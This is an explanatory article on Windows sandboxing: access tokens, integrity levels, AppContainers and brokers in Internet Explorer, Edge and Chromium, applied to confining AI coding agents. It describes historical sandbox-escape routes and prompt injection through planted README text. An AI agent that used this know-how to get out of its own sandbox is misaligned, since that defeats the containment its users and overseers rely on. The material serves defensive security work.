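# Browser sandbox escapes on Windows and their lessons for isolating AI agents

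## How Windows limits what a process can do

A sandbox is a set of restrictions that let a program do its work while keeping it away from the rest of the computer. Web browsers need one because they download code written by strangers and run it on the user's machine. If a hostile page exploits a flaw and takes over the part of the browser that displays it, the sandbox keeps the attacker from the user's documents. Since 2025, software makers have faced the same problem with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands and tools. A coding agent writes commands that its user may never read, and it often runs them on a computer that also holds the user's mail and passwords. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes process isolation, which runs "model-generated code" in a process that cannot reach files and network domains that a set policy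 does not allow.

Chromium is the open-source project behind Google Chrome and Microsoft Edge. *Sandbox*, the design document for its Windows sandbox, assumes that a sandboxed process is running malicious code from almost the moment it starts. The same assumption makes sense for an AI agent, and many of the same Windows mechanisms, some of which date from Windows 2000, can restrict what the agent can do.

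### Tokens, access lists and handles

Windows applies its restrictions to processes, which are running instances of programs, each with its own memory. Every process has an access token that records which user it runs for. Microsoft's *Access Tokens* explains that Windows creates the token when a user logs on and gives a copy to every process that runs for that user. The token contains security identifiers (SIDs), which Windows uses to identify users, groups, sessions and applications. It has one SID for the user, one for each of the user's groups and one for the current logon session. The token also lists privileges, which are rights to perform system-wide operations such as loading a device driver.

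Every process gets a copy of the user's access token, so a game, a word processor and a script written by an AI agent normally all run with the same user's identity and can open whatever that user can. Windows has always done more to protect users from one another than to protect a user from their own programs, and most of the mechanisms described below are attempts to make up for that.

Files, registry keys, processes and many other Windows objects carry an access control list (ACL). Each entry in the list names a SID and allows or denies it certain rights. When a process asks to open an object, it specifies the rights it wants, and Windows compares the token with the list. Microsoft's *How AccessCheck Works* and Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* between them give the order of events:

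1. Windows compares the integrity level of the process, a label for how far to trust it, with the level of the object. If the process ranks lower, Windows normally rules out writing, whatever the ACL allows.
2. If the object has no ACL at all, Windows grants the rights that remain.
3. If there is an ACL, Windows reads its entries in order and skips any whose SID does not appear in the token. A matching entry that denies a requested right ends the check in refusal. A matching entry that allows some of the requested rights crosses them off.
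4. Once Windows has crossed off every requested right, it grants access. If the entries run out first, it refuses.

An object with no access control list is open to everyone, whereas an empty list grants no access. The order of entries also matters, because an entry that denies access has no effect if earlier entries have already granted everything requested.

A process that passes the check receives a handle, which is its reference to the open object. The handle's access rights are fixed at that moment, and Windows does not check the ACL again when the process uses the handle. Microsoft's *The security check happens at the acquisition of the handle* (2020) puts it this way: "Once you get the handle, it's yours to keep." If an administrator later tightens the ACL, the existing handle keeps the access it had.

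Windows checks a file's ACL when a process opens the file, and the resulting handle keeps the rights granted at that point. Sandbox designers rely on this to let a trusted process open one file and pass the handle to a restricted process that could not have opened the file itself. A handle passed on by accident also keeps its rights, and changing the ACL later does not revoke them.

### Restricted tokens: one file, two attempts

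A program can make a weaker copy of its own token and start another process with it. Starting a process under a different token usually requires a special privilege, but according to Microsoft's *Restricted Tokens*, using a weaker copy of the program's own token does not, so an ordinary application can build a sandbox without an administrator's help.

The program can weaken the copied token by removing privileges. It can also mark groups as "deny-only", so that Windows still applies ACL entries that deny those groups access but ignores entries that allow it. Deleting a group instead could give the copy more access than the original, because entries denying that group access would no longer apply. Lastly, the program can add a second list of SIDs to the token. Windows then runs the ACL check once with the token's ordinary SIDs and once with the second list, and grants only the access that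 both checks allow.

Suppose a user named Ana, who is not an administrator, has a file called letter.txt. The three entries in its ACL give full control to the operating system's own account, the Administrators group and Ana. The file has no integrity label, so Windows treats it as medium integrity.

Ana's text editor requests read and write access to the file. The editor runs at medium integrity, so the first step blocks neither right. Windows skips the first two entries because neither entry's SID is in the editor's token. The third entry names Ana and allows both rights, so Windows returns a handle that the editor can use to read and write the file.

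Now suppose a second program makes the same request with a restricted token. This token still contains Ana's SID, fully enabled, and still has medium integrity. The only difference is a second list of SIDs, which contains only the null SID. Microsoft's *Well-known SIDs* defines the null SID as "a group with no members". The integrity check again blocks neither right, and the first pass through the ACL succeeds as it did for the editor. On the second pass, Windows looks only for entries that name the null SID. The ACL has none, so the second pass grants neither right and Windows denies the request.

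Adding an entry that lets Everyone read the file would not help, because that group is not on the second list either. Hardly any ACL mentions the null SID, so a process with this token can open almost nothing itself and has to use handles that other processes pass to it. Chromium uses such a list for its most tightly confined processes. The list does not block access to objects with no ACL, because the second pass has no entries to check. This includes files on disks in the old FAT format, which stores no ACLs.

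Less restrictive lists are possible. Microsoft's *Practical Windows Sandboxing Part 1*, written by an engineer who had built such a sandbox for Office documents, describes a folder whose ACL gives the user full control but gives a special group for restricted code only read access. The first pass allows full control and the second allows only reading, so the process can only read. Windows also offers a write-restricted token, for which it makes the second pass only when a process wants to write. OpenAI chose this variant for the Windows sandbox of its Codex agent.

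The same engineer says that dropping groups and privileges is not enough without a second list, and calls a sandbox that does only this a speed bump. The user's own SID would still be enabled in the token, and Windows by default gives users full access to their own processes, so the confined program could take over one of the user's unconfined programs and get the original rights back.

The same engineer considers SAFER, an earlier sandboxing effort that Microsoft shipped with Windows 2000, something of a failure because it tried to confine general-purpose applications that weren't written with a sandbox in mind. A browser maker can avoid this problem by rewriting the browser, but the maker of a coding agent has much less room to do so, because the agent has to run compilers, package installers and scripts that other people wrote for an unrestricted user account.

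### Integrity levels, jobs, desktops and AppContainers

Tokens and ACLs determine which processes can open which objects. Windows has several other mechanisms that impose different kinds of limits, and a tight sandbox has to combine them.

**Integrity levels** rank processes and objects by trust: untrusted, low, medium, high and system. Most programs run at medium, and those the user starts with administrator rights run at high. According to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*, objects without a label count as medium, so a low-integrity process cannot alter most files on the disk, even where the ACL would let its user do so. Windows also stops a low-integrity process from sending most kinds of window message to programs at higher levels.

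The default rule blocks writing to higher integrity levels but not reading from them, except for the memory of other processes. A low-integrity program can therefore normally read the same documents as its user. It can also open network connections, so the mechanism doesn't prevent it from sending those documents away. Programs at different levels still share the clipboard and the screen. These limits are intentional. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* names tampering as the main problem to solve and describes the mechanism as "not intended as an application sandbox", though developers may use it as one part of a sandbox.

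**Job objects** set limits on groups of processes. A job can cap memory, processor time and the number of processes running at once, and a cap of one prevents a sandboxed program from starting any others. It can also block use of the clipboard, changes to display settings and the hooks one program uses to intercept another's input. Child processes join their parent's job by default, but Microsoft's *Job Objects* lists exceptions that a sandbox designer has to know. A job cannot control which files a process opens. Microsoft's *Practical Windows Sandboxing Part 2*, written in 2007 by the engineer behind the Office sandbox, reported that jobs could not stop ordinary network connections either.

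The limit on the number of processes is much less useful for an agent than for a browser. A browser can forbid the process that displays a page from starting any other program, but an agent has to start programs to build or test software.

**Separate desktops** prevent a confined program from sending fake keystrokes or commands to an unconfined one through window messages. A desktop is a Windows object that contains the windows and menus of a group of programs. A computer can have several desktops, but the user sees only one. Microsoft's *Desktops* states that window messages pass only between processes on the same desktop, which is why Microsoft advises developers to run programs with restricted tokens on a desktop of their own. A separate desktop uses only about 4 MB of memory, according to Chromium's developers, but it restricts very little besides window messages.

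**AppContainers** are the closest thing Windows has to a ready-made sandbox. An AppContainer process runs at low integrity with a token that identifies the application as well as the user. Windows denies it most access unless an ACL entry allows the application in or the developer has declared a capability, which is a named permission such as connecting to the internet. Microsoft's *AppContainer isolation* lists the camera, the microphone, the user's credentials and other programs' windows among the things the container closes off. It also lists the network, which jobs and integrity levels leave open.

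Microsoft notes that an AppContainer restricts reading less than writing, and every AppContainer can access any object whose ACL admits the group of all application packages. A stricter version replaces that group with a narrower one, so someone, usually the installer, must add suitable ACL entries to every file the program will need. Chromium's developers can list those files in advance, but an agent's developers cannot, because the files depend on which project the user opens next and which tools that project requires.

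All these mechanisms depend on the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandboxed process still uses the same kernel as every other program, and Chromium's developers concede that there is "no practical way" to prevent it from calling system services. If one of those services has a bug that skips the normal checks, even the strictest token does not help.

### Brokers, harnesses and escapes

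A process that cannot open anything is safe but cannot do useful work, so browsers split themselves into a sandboxed process and a broker, which has the user's ordinary rights. The broker starts the sandboxed process and performs permitted actions for it. When the sandboxed process needs a file, it sends the broker a request. The broker checks the request against a policy fixed in advance, then either refuses or performs the action and returns the result. Chromium also checks the policy inside the sandboxed process to save time, but its developers do not count that check as security because they assume an attacker controls everything in that process.

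The arrangement shifts part of the responsibility for access control from Windows to the browser maker. Windows checks the broker's token, which allows access to almost anything the user owns. The broker's code must decide whether to grant each request, and an error there can give the sandboxed process access that the kernel would have refused.

In an AI agent, the harness is in a similar position. The language model only produces text, and the harness is the program that takes the commands in that text and passes them to the computer. It usually runs with the user's full rights. In a sandboxed agent, the harness starts each command in a process with reduced rights, and Windows checks access as it did for letter.txt. Actions the harness carries out in its own process, such as editing a file for the model, happen outside the sandbox and are subject only to the harness's own checks.

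Browsers and agents differ more in how an attacker gets in than in the mechanisms Windows uses to confine them. To run their own code inside a browser's sandboxed process, attackers generally need to exploit a programming error. With an agent, they can try prompt injection, which means placing text in a file, web page or message that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. This requires no memory corruption, because the agent is designed to run commands. Windows cannot distinguish a command the user wanted from one a stranger planted in a README file, because the same harness starts both with the same token.

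A Windows process keeps its integrity level even after it reads untrusted data. Some older security models lower a process's level when this happens, and Microsoft considered doing the same in Windows Vista. It decided against this partly because a process might already hold handles to trusted objects when its level dropped, and closing them all would disrupt the program. Windows instead relies on developers to run programs at a low integrity level if they handle untrusted data, or to have those programs verify the data first, but it does not enforce either.

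From here on, a sandbox escape means gaining access that the sandbox policy was meant to deny, regardless of how much damage results. If the policy lets an agent change files only in one directory, its workspace, then changing even a harmless file elsewhere is an escape. Deleting everything in the workspace is not, even if an injected instruction causes it and the user might lose a week's work. Similarly, a low-integrity program that reads the user's letters has not escaped from its integrity level, because that level does not forbid reading. An escape can result from a broker that grants requests it should refuse, a stray handle or a badly set ACL, without any bug in Windows.

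### What Microsoft undertakes to repair

In 2018, Microsoft first published criteria for deciding which Windows vulnerabilities receive a security update, and it last revised them on 20 May 2026. A flaw meets the criteria if it violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature and is severe enough. Microsoft intends to address such flaws in supported versions through an update or guidance where commercially reasonable. By default, it considers other flaws for a later version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

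In these criteria, Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. It names ten boundaries and says that a component is not a boundary unless Microsoft has explicitly named it as one. Under that rule, the mechanisms a sandbox designer might use are classified as follows.

| Mechanism | Status in the 2026 criteria |
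|---|---|
| AppContainer | Boundary, within the limits of the container's capabilities |
| Separate user account | Boundary |
| Separate logon session | Boundary |
| Hyper-V virtual machine | Boundary |
| Restricted token | Not named |
| Integrity level | Not named |
| Job object | Not named |
| Separate desktop | Not named |
| Block on creating child processes | Defence in depth, with no update by default |
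| Windows Server Container | Expressly not a boundary against hostile code |

Microsoft also lists the separation between processes as a security boundary, but this offers limited help. The boundary is meant to stop an *unauthorized* process from tampering with another, and two programs run by the same user normally have authority over each other. Some flaws in restricted tokens may still qualify for an update because Microsoft services access control as a security feature, with the goal that no user or group can reach a resource without authorization. But a restricted process runs as the same user as the processes around it, so it is unclear whether a gap that lets it reach that user's own files would qualify. A flaw that also breaches a named boundary, such as the one around the kernel, has a much clearer claim to an update.

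Chromium's developers write that the token and the job object together "define a security boundary", meaning that processes sharing both are in the same security context. This use of the phrase is reasonable, but it can mislead because it does not imply any commitment from Microsoft.

If a product's sandbox relies on an unlisted mechanism, its maker may have to deal with security flaws in that mechanism alone. Microsoft's 2007 article *PsExec, User Account Control and Security Boundaries* says that because integrity levels do not define a boundary, possible attacks across them "are not security bugs", however easy or far-reaching. A company that learns of such an attack on its agent can change its own product, add another layer of protection or wait for a future version of Windows. One way to add a layer is to combine AppContainer restrictions with a restricted token, as Chromium can do,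 so that at least part of the sandbox is something Microsoft has committed to maintain.

When Microsoft lists a security boundary, it commits to fixing flaws that let attackers cross it, but the listing doesn't measure the boundary's strength. Attackers do break through listed boundaries, and users remain exposed until the update arrives. The commitment also depends on configuration, because Microsoft defines the AppContainer boundary by the capabilities of the particular container. If a developer gives an agent's container internet access and an ACL entry for the user's whole documents folder, an agent that uploads the folder has not crossed a boundary. Administrator rights weaken the protection further, since Microsoft does not treat the separation between administrators and the main Windows kernel as a security boundary.

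Microsoft applied this distinction to its own browser well before it published the criteria. The 2007 article gives Internet Explorer's Protected Mode, which relied on integrity levels, as an example of a sandbox that was worth having but was not a security boundary.

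## Internet Explorer's Protected Mode: isolation by integrity level

Protected Mode came with Internet Explorer 7 on Windows Vista. *Strengthening the Microsoft Edge Sandbox* (Microsoft, 2017) dates it to 2007 and calls it the first web browser sandbox. Protected Mode relied mainly on integrity levels. The process that displayed web pages ran at low integrity, and Windows treats most of a user's files as medium integrity, so an attacker who took over that process could read those files but not change them.

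### Why Microsoft left the browser partly open

Microsoft's designers, like Chromium's, assumed that an attacker already controlled the process displaying the page. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* explains that isolating this process completely from the rest of the computer would have spoiled ordinary browsing. A browser needs to read the user's files to upload a photo to a website, and it needs to start other programs to open a PDF automatically.

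Add-ons were another obstacle. Internet Explorer loaded toolbars and ActiveX controls, which are small programs that web pages can use, into its own process, and many of them came from other companies. In February 2006, Friedman announced in *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* that add-ons would run at low integrity along with the browser, even if the user had logged in as an administrator. Some add-ons expected to write to the user's folders and registry settings, so Microsoft put a compatibility layer between them and Windows. If an add-on tried to append text to an existing file, the layer copied the file to a low-integrity folder and changed the copy, which the add-on got the next time it read the file. Microsoft expected this to keep most old add-ons working without changes.

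Two brokers handled actions that needed more access than Protected Mode allowed. One ran at medium integrity and could save a download in the user's own folders, for example. The other ran at high integrity and installed ActiveX controls, but only after asking the user. The browser also asked the user before letting an add-on start another program, unless the registry listed that program as one to start silently. *Escaping from Microsoft's Protected Mode Internet Explorer* (Keetch, 2010) gives Microsoft Word as an example of a program that could start at medium integrity without a prompt.

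One reader of the 2006 announcement objected that inexperienced users would click through these prompts without understanding them, and asked Microsoft to limit instead what ActiveX controls could do. The browser team replied that it was also disabling most ActiveX controls for internet sites.

Internet Explorer sorted pages into zones, and by default Protected Mode confined pages from the internet but not those from trusted sites, the local computer or a company's internal network. Keetch attributes these exemptions to Microsoft's commitment to backwards compatibility. If a site stopped working in Protected Mode, the quick fix in Microsoft's *Application Compatibility* was to add it to the trusted list, where it ran without the sandbox.

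### Reading and sending

Code running in a hijacked low-integrity browser could read the user's documents and most of the registry. According to Microsoft, it could also log on to other network services as the current user. It could send requests to many services on the same computer, because Windows did not apply integrity levels to most forms of communication between processes. It could also shut down higher-integrity programs in the user's session.

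Protected Mode made it much harder for an attacker to do lasting damage. As long as the sandbox held, malicious code could not install software, alter the user's documents or add itself to the programs that start with Windows. Keetch calls this benefit recoverability, because restarting the computer would remove the malicious code. If nobody restarted the computer, the code could keep running for a long time.

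Microsoft's description of the integrity mechanism says that preventing disclosure of information "is not a goal". The security researcher Dino Dai Zovi, whom Keetch quotes, joked in 2010 that an exploit in Protected Mode couldn't harm the system and could "only upload all of your sensitive information to the attacker".

Suppose an attacker takes over Ana's browser and finds letter.txt, the file from the earlier example. The attacker's code requests only read access, so Windows returns a handle, as it did for Ana's text editor. The code then sends the letter out over an ordinary network connection. Protected Mode has worked as Microsoft designed it, so there is no flaw to patch. Ana cannot undo the theft by restoring the file from a backup, as she could if the attacker had damaged it.

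To steal the letter, a program needs permission both to read it and to send it somewhere. Removing either permission would prevent this kind of theft, but a browser needs a network connection, so Microsoft's main option was to limit what the browser could read.

A comparison by the security company Accuvant found that Internet Explorer's sandbox did not restrict reading files, using the network or creating processes, while Chrome's blocked almost everything the researchers tried (The Register, 2011). Google had paid for the study, as Dark Reading's *Chrome Shines Bright in Controversial Security Fight* noted, but Microsoft's own documentation confirms the findings on reading files and network access. Internet Explorer still offered more protection than Firefox, which ran with the same rights as the user's ordinary programs, according to Black Hat's *Showcase Showdown Browser Security March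 Webcast*.

### Ways out of Protected Mode

Attackers who wanted to change files as well as read them had to escape Protected Mode. In *Getting out of Jail*, Skywing (2007) called integrity levels "essentially a bolt-on" to the existing Windows security design. Skywing thought the idea was sound in theory but left plenty of room for mistakes in practice. Skywing escaped through a leaked handle, which kept its original rights inside the low-integrity process.

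Keetch reviewed the weaknesses more systematically in a 2010 paper. Some resources, most importantly network connections, had no integrity label for Windows to check. A service on the same computer could not distinguish a hijacked browser's requests from an ordinary program's, so an attacker might get the service to act on the browser's behalf. This gap allowed the first known escape, which Microsoft fixed while Vista was in beta.

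Low-integrity and medium-integrity programs also shared resources that older software had no reason to distrust. Windows programs often find shared objects by name, and before Vista they could reasonably assume that an object with the expected name was genuine. In Protected Mode, a hijacked browser could create an object with that name first. Microsoft gave this as a reason for not calling Protected Mode a security boundary. The shared clipboard posed a similar risk, because the browser could replace copied text before the user pasted it into a more trusted program.

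Internet Explorer had a list of programs it could start silently at medium integrity, and attackers could target these too. They could look for a bug in one of the programs or for a legitimate option that did something dangerous. Other software makers could add their own programs to the list, so installing an unrelated product could weaken the browser's sandbox.

Internet Explorer decided whether to confine a page based on where it came from, so if attackers could get their page into a trusted zone, it would run outside the sandbox. Keetch combined this weakness with the lack of integrity checks on network connections to build a reliable escape. It worked on computers in a company domain, where the zone for internal pages was on by default, and gave the attacker the user's full rights.

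The escape let an attacker use the same browser flaw twice, first to take over the confined process and then an unconfined one. A sandbox is supposed to force attackers to find a second flaw. Keetch argued that once someone knew a general method like this, Protected Mode added little to the effort an attack required. At the time, Protected Mode still stopped most malicious code from surviving a restart, mainly because attackers hadn't yet adapted their code to run at low integrity.

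Another escape, which came out of the Pwn2Own hacking contest in 2011, again involved how the browser decided which processes to confine. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Microsoft Internet Explorer Protected Mode Bypass Vulnerability* (2011), a new Internet Explorer process checked the integrity level of the file it was opening, and files written by the confined process carried a low label.

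Keetch concluded that integrity levels alone could not make a sandbox on Vista but might usefully supplement restricted tokens. Chromium uses them this way, as one of four mechanisms. Microsoft had told Keetch that it intended to make Protected Mode a security boundary in a later version of Internet Explorer, but it had not committed to patching escapes before then. When Keetch's method resurfaced some years later, Microsoft's *Bolstering Protected Mode* advised users to turn on Protected Mode for internal pages, disable the zone for those pages or switch to a newer sandbox. Microsoft also admitted in the article that, because of compatibility concerns, it had configured neither the old sandbox nor the new one as securely as possible.

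### Enhanced Protected Mode

Microsoft introduced a newer sandbox, Enhanced Protected Mode, with Internet Explorer 10. On Windows 8 it ran web pages in an AppContainer, which blocked both reading and writing on most of the disk, so code in a hijacked tab could no longer open the user's documents, pictures or videos. Microsoft's *Understanding Enhanced Protected Mode* explains that the container could connect to the internet but could not accept incoming connections or contact other programs on the same computer, and these limits also blocked Keetch's escape.

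By default, the container could not reach private networks, such as a company's or a home's. Whether this block applied depended on how the user had classified the network. Eric Lawrence, who wrote the article, could open a home router's settings page from inside the sandbox because Lawrence had once told Windows that the home network was public.

On the ordinary Windows desktop, Microsoft left Enhanced Protected Mode off by default because very few add-ons worked with it. Under Vista's design, an add-on needed a broker only to write to protected places. Enhanced Protected Mode required one for reading from them too, and Microsoft warned that every such broker needed a thorough security audit. If a page needed an incompatible ActiveX control, the browser offered to reload the page in the old low-integrity mode. Three years later, Tomonaga (2015) still advised users to check their add-ons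 before turning the feature on, in *Enhanced Protected Mode in Internet Explorer*.

Yason (2014), in *Diving Into IE 10's Enhanced Protected Mode Sandbox*, found that a hijacked tab could still list the installed programs and read many of their files, because Windows lets every AppContainer read the system and program folders. It could also read the user's list of recently opened documents, typed web addresses and any login cookies stored in the same container. Microsoft had not added a separate desktop, a restricted token or strict job limits, so the tab could take screenshots and, in some circumstances, read the clipboard. Enhanced Protected Mode protected the letter on Ana's disk, but the tab might still capture the letter if she had it open on her screen. The tab could send everything it collected to an attacker over the internet.

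Some escapes exploited the brokers' rules. In one case that Yason describes, the browser could start a Windows troubleshooting tool at medium integrity without asking the user, even though certain options made the tool run scripts. Yason also found that the broker could misread a request to start a program, so that it approved one program and Windows started another. Microsoft patched this flaw in July 2013. An agent's harness that approves commands by reading their text runs the same risk if it interprets a command differently from the shell that runs it.

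### Edge's tighter container

Microsoft Edge, the successor to Internet Explorer, did not support ActiveX, so Microsoft could run all of it in AppContainers from the start. Before its move to Chromium, Edge used separate containers for internet pages, internal pages, browser extensions and the Flash player. A flaw in an internet page therefore did not automatically give an attacker access to the pages that control a home router.

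In 2017, Microsoft tightened the container for web content by removing the general access that Windows gives to all application packages. On its own, this would have turned the browser into what Microsoft's engineers called a "highly secure brick". They then added narrow capabilities one at a time until Edge worked again, and used reports from volunteer testers to find any access they had missed. Microsoft reported these reductions in what the sandboxed process could reach:

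| Resource | Reduction in access | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Mutexes, which programs use to take turns with a resource | 100% | A hostile process can hold one and make other programs hang |
| WinRT and DCOM programming interfaces | 90% | They give access to large amounts of code outside the sandbox |
| Events and symbolic links | 70% | Attackers use links to redirect trusted programs to the wrong object |
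| Devices | 40% | Device drivers may contain flaws that Microsoft does not control |

These percentages measure how much Microsoft removed from an attacker's reach, not how many attacks the change would stop. A single serious flaw in the remaining interfaces could still allow an escape, and Microsoft acknowledged that the reductions did not guarantee safety. It considered the brokers the main remaining threat. Other security measures had created new brokers, because Microsoft had moved the component that turns JavaScript into machine code to a separate process with permissions that the web content process lacked. Microsoft gave that component its own tightened container.

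### Integrity labels for coding agents

Some AI agents still use the mechanism behind the original Protected Mode. The Windows sandbox in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, puts a low integrity label on the files and directories it needs to change (Google, *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*). The labels remain after the session ends, until the user resets them. OpenAI rejected this approach for Codex because a low label lets every low-integrity process, not just the agent, write to the user's project (Wiesen, *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*).

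A low integrity label also doesn't stop the agent from reading other files. Unless its developers add other limits, an agent running at low integrity can read a password file in the user's profile and send it over the network, as a hijacked browser could in 2007. On macOS, Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile similarly confines writing to the project directory but allows broad file reading and network access. Google offers stricter profiles that limit reading or send network traffic through a proxy, but users have to select them.

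## Chromium: deny almost everything and use a broker

When Google launched Chrome in 2008, its engineers took nearly the opposite approach from Protected Mode. They split the browser into several processes and gave the riskiest ones almost no access. Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that these processes, called renderers, interpret HTML and run JavaScript, two tasks that were among the most popular targets for attacks on browsers. A renderer turns a web page's code into a picture and passes it to the main browser process, which acts as the broker.

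### Planning for a hijacked renderer

Chromium's developers have good reason to assume that an attacker controls the renderer. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) announced 370 security fixes in a single version of Chrome that July. Some of those flaws were probably outside the renderers, since the count covers the whole browser, but software that needed so many fixes is likely to need more. Chromium's *Quarterly Updates* reported in early 2026 that the security team was seeing more security bugs because AI models had become better at finding them.

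Under this assumption, an attacker could alter any check inside the renderer, so the Windows kernel or the broker must enforce the limits. In the design document, Chromium's developers choose to let Windows guard its own objects rather than extend the kernel with a new security model. They also don't count emulating or patching code as security.

The developers also apply the principle of least privilege to the broker, so the sandbox has to work for users without administrator rights. They want the sandbox to have almost no effect on speed. An uncompromised renderer doesn't try to access resources it is denied, so it rarely has to wait for the broker to check a request.

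### The renderer's token

Chromium derives the renderer's token from the user's token, so any auditing an administrator has set up still connects the process to that user. It then removes nearly everything that grants access. The token has no privileges. The user's SID and all group SIDs except the logon session's are deny-only. The second list of SIDs contains only the null SID, and the integrity level is untrusted.

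Suppose code in a hijacked renderer tries to read letter.txt, the file from the earlier examples. The integrity check normally blocks only writing, so Windows goes on to check the ACL. On the first pass, it ignores the entry that gives Ana full control, because her SID is deny-only in this token. The second pass would also fail, because no entry names the null SID. Windows therefore refuses to open the file, which an attacker could have read and uploaded from Protected Mode. If the code tries to change the letter, Windows refuses earlier, at the integrity check.

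The lack of privileges also helps with files that have no ACL, which the second list alone does not protect. Windows normally gives processes a privilege that lets them pass through folders without a check on each one. A table in Mozilla's copy of the sandbox code shows that the renderer's token lacks this privilege, though the next looser token keeps it. If the root folder of a disk has an ACL, a renderer therefore cannot reach even the unprotected files below it.

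A renderer starts at low integrity and drops to untrusted once it is running. According to a comment in Chromium's code, the lower level prevents renderers from manipulating low-integrity processes, including some of the browser's own. The developers concede that integrity levels are "a bit redundant" beside the other restrictions, but the levels have no noticeable effect on speed or memory use.

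Windows XP performed no useful access check on network connections, so a hijacked renderer might have been able to contact any computer. Vista added a check, which the renderer's token fails. Chromium can also add AppContainer attributes to the restricted token without granting any capabilities. Windows then refuses network access because the token lacks the capability for connecting to the internet.

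The design document presents the renderer's AppContainer as part of the sandbox, but the source code that Chromium published in late 2025 leaves it off by default. Google can turn such features on remotely, so some copies of Chrome may still run with it on. The setting matters because the AppContainer is the only one of the renderer's restrictions that Microsoft names as a security boundary.

### The job and the hidden desktop

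The screen, keyboard and mouse have no ACLs for Windows to check, so a weak token doesn't block access to them. Chromium restricts that access with a job object and a separate desktop.

The job prevents a renderer from using the clipboard, intercepting other programs' input or broadcasting messages to their windows. It also blocks changes to the display and to settings that affect the whole session, such as which mouse button is primary. A renderer cannot use windows created outside its job, and because each renderer has its own job, renderers cannot use one another's windows. The job also allows only one process.

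Chromium could also use the job to limit processor time, memory and disk activity, but according to the design document, it currently does not. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* describes processor time and memory as the only resources a sandboxed process can use freely. A hostile page can therefore still slow the computer down.

Renderers run on a desktop that the user never sees. If Ana has her letter open on the normal desktop, a hijacked renderer cannot record what she types or take a screenshot, although a hijacked tab in Enhanced Protected Mode could do both.

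### How a renderer gets its work done

A process with only the renderer's strict token could not start properly, because Windows opens many resources while loading a program. Microsoft has not documented these resources and may change them at any time. Chromium therefore gives the renderer two tokens. The strict one applies to the whole process, and a more permissive one applies temporarily to its first thread, the sequence of instructions that starts the program. Once the renderer has loaded what it needs, it discards the permissive token and cannot get it back.

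The renderer must give up its permissive start-up token before it processes any data from the web. It must also close any sensitive handles it opened with that token, because a handle keeps its access rights after the token is gone. The FAQ advises against using some large Windows components during start-up because they leave handles open to save time later.

After that, almost everything a renderer uses comes from the browser process, which opens the resource and passes over a handle. The FAQ recommends that sandboxed code do little more than read data from a pipe (a channel between two processes) or shared memory, process it and write the result back, as Chromium's page-rendering code does.

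For the remaining cases, the broker has a list of rules. A rule can cover files, pipes, registry keys, new processes or the objects that programs use to coordinate their work, and it permits those whose names match a pattern. For example, a rule might let a process read the log files in a particular folder but not write to them. The broker sets the rules before it starts the process and cannot change them while the process is running.

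Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* (2020) shows that the file rules on this list let renderers read the system's fonts and connect to pipes whose names began with "chrome.", and the sandbox blocked all other attempts to open files. Even these simple rules require care because Windows can give a file a second, shortened name, so the browser process has to convert short names to full ones before it compares them with the rules.

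Some code in the renderer was written to call Windows directly rather than through a broker. To keep it working, Chromium patches certain Windows functions inside the renderer so that they forward permitted requests to the browser process, which checks the rules again before it acts.

These patches provide compatibility and add no security. An attacker who controls the renderer can remove them or call the kernel directly, but the request then reaches Windows with the renderer's own token, and Windows refuses it. An attacker who leaves the patches in place gets only what the broker's rules allow. A sandbox that relied on the patches to block forbidden calls would fail once an attacker bypassed them.

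The broker still has to read messages from a process that may be hostile, and an error in the code that does this can let an attacker escape the sandbox, as happened in Operation ForumTroll. Chromium's developers accept this risk because a small messaging system is easier to write and check correctly than an entire browser engine.

### Blocking win32k

Even the strictest token still lets a renderer call the kernel, where an attacker may find a flaw. The developers were therefore too optimistic when they wrote in 2008 that the token made a renderer "useless to an attacker".

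Win32k, the part of the kernel that handles windows and much of the drawing on the screen, had an especially bad security record. Forshaw (2016), a researcher in Google's Project Zero security team, traces the problem to the 1990s. Most of this code originally ran outside the kernel, but that was too slow on the computers of the time, so Microsoft moved much of it inside for Windows NT 4. Every process, even a tightly confined one, could then make more than a thousand additional kinds of call to the kernel. One research project found 31 flaws in win32k.

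Windows 8 introduced a policy that blocks all win32k calls from a process. No program in a standard Windows installation used it, and Chromium's developers worked for about two years before they could turn it on for renderers. Among other changes, they had to switch from font code that relied on win32k to DirectWrite, a Microsoft library that draws text outside the kernel.

Plugins such as Flash ran in separate processes, which the block did not cover. In July 2015, files leaked from the spyware company Hacking Team included a working attack on Chrome. It used one flaw to take over Flash and another in win32k to escape the sandbox. Forshaw decided to extend the block to plugins, and the work took almost ten months.

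Flash and Chrome's PDF viewer used win32k almost entirely to find out which fonts were installed. Forshaw could fix the PDF viewer with code from its Linux and macOS versions, but only Adobe could change Flash.

Copy-protected video was a harder problem because it used a few win32k calls to encrypt the signal to the screen, and Forshaw's contact at Adobe had no access to the code that made them. So Forshaw had the sandbox forward those calls to another Chrome process that could still use win32k.

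Testing took longer than writing the code. On Windows 8.1 and earlier, the block made Chrome less stable. Forshaw suspected antivirus programs and other software that load their own code into Chrome's processes, because that code might call win32k and crash. Google therefore first released the block for plugins on Windows 10 only.

The block had already stopped a real attack from escaping the sandbox by the time Forshaw described the work. Gaynor's *Chrome + Windows Exploit* examines a 2019 attack that used another win32k flaw and concludes that a sandboxed Chrome process on Windows 10 could not have reached the vulnerable code. Older systems had less protection. On 32-bit Windows 7, Chromium's diagnostics in 2020 showed only two basic protections against memory attacks, and neither blocked win32k.

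Microsoft built a less drastic version for its Edge browser, a filter that blocks some win32k calls and allows others. A filter requires fewer changes to the browser, but an attacker may find a flaw in one of the allowed calls. When Forshaw asked about the attack that Chrome had blocked, Microsoft said only that the filter would stop every instance seen so far. Blocking all of win32k also stops variants that use calls the filter allows. Renderers can still make ordinary system calls, but researchers have found exploitable flaws in those less often.

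### Forbidding new processes and new code

A hijacked renderer might try to start a second process with fewer restrictions than its own. Forshaw (2020) lists four obstacles:

1. The kernel limits which tokens an unprivileged process can give to a new one.
2. The sandbox makes it hard to get hold of a suitable token.
3. The job allows only one process, and the renderer already takes that place.
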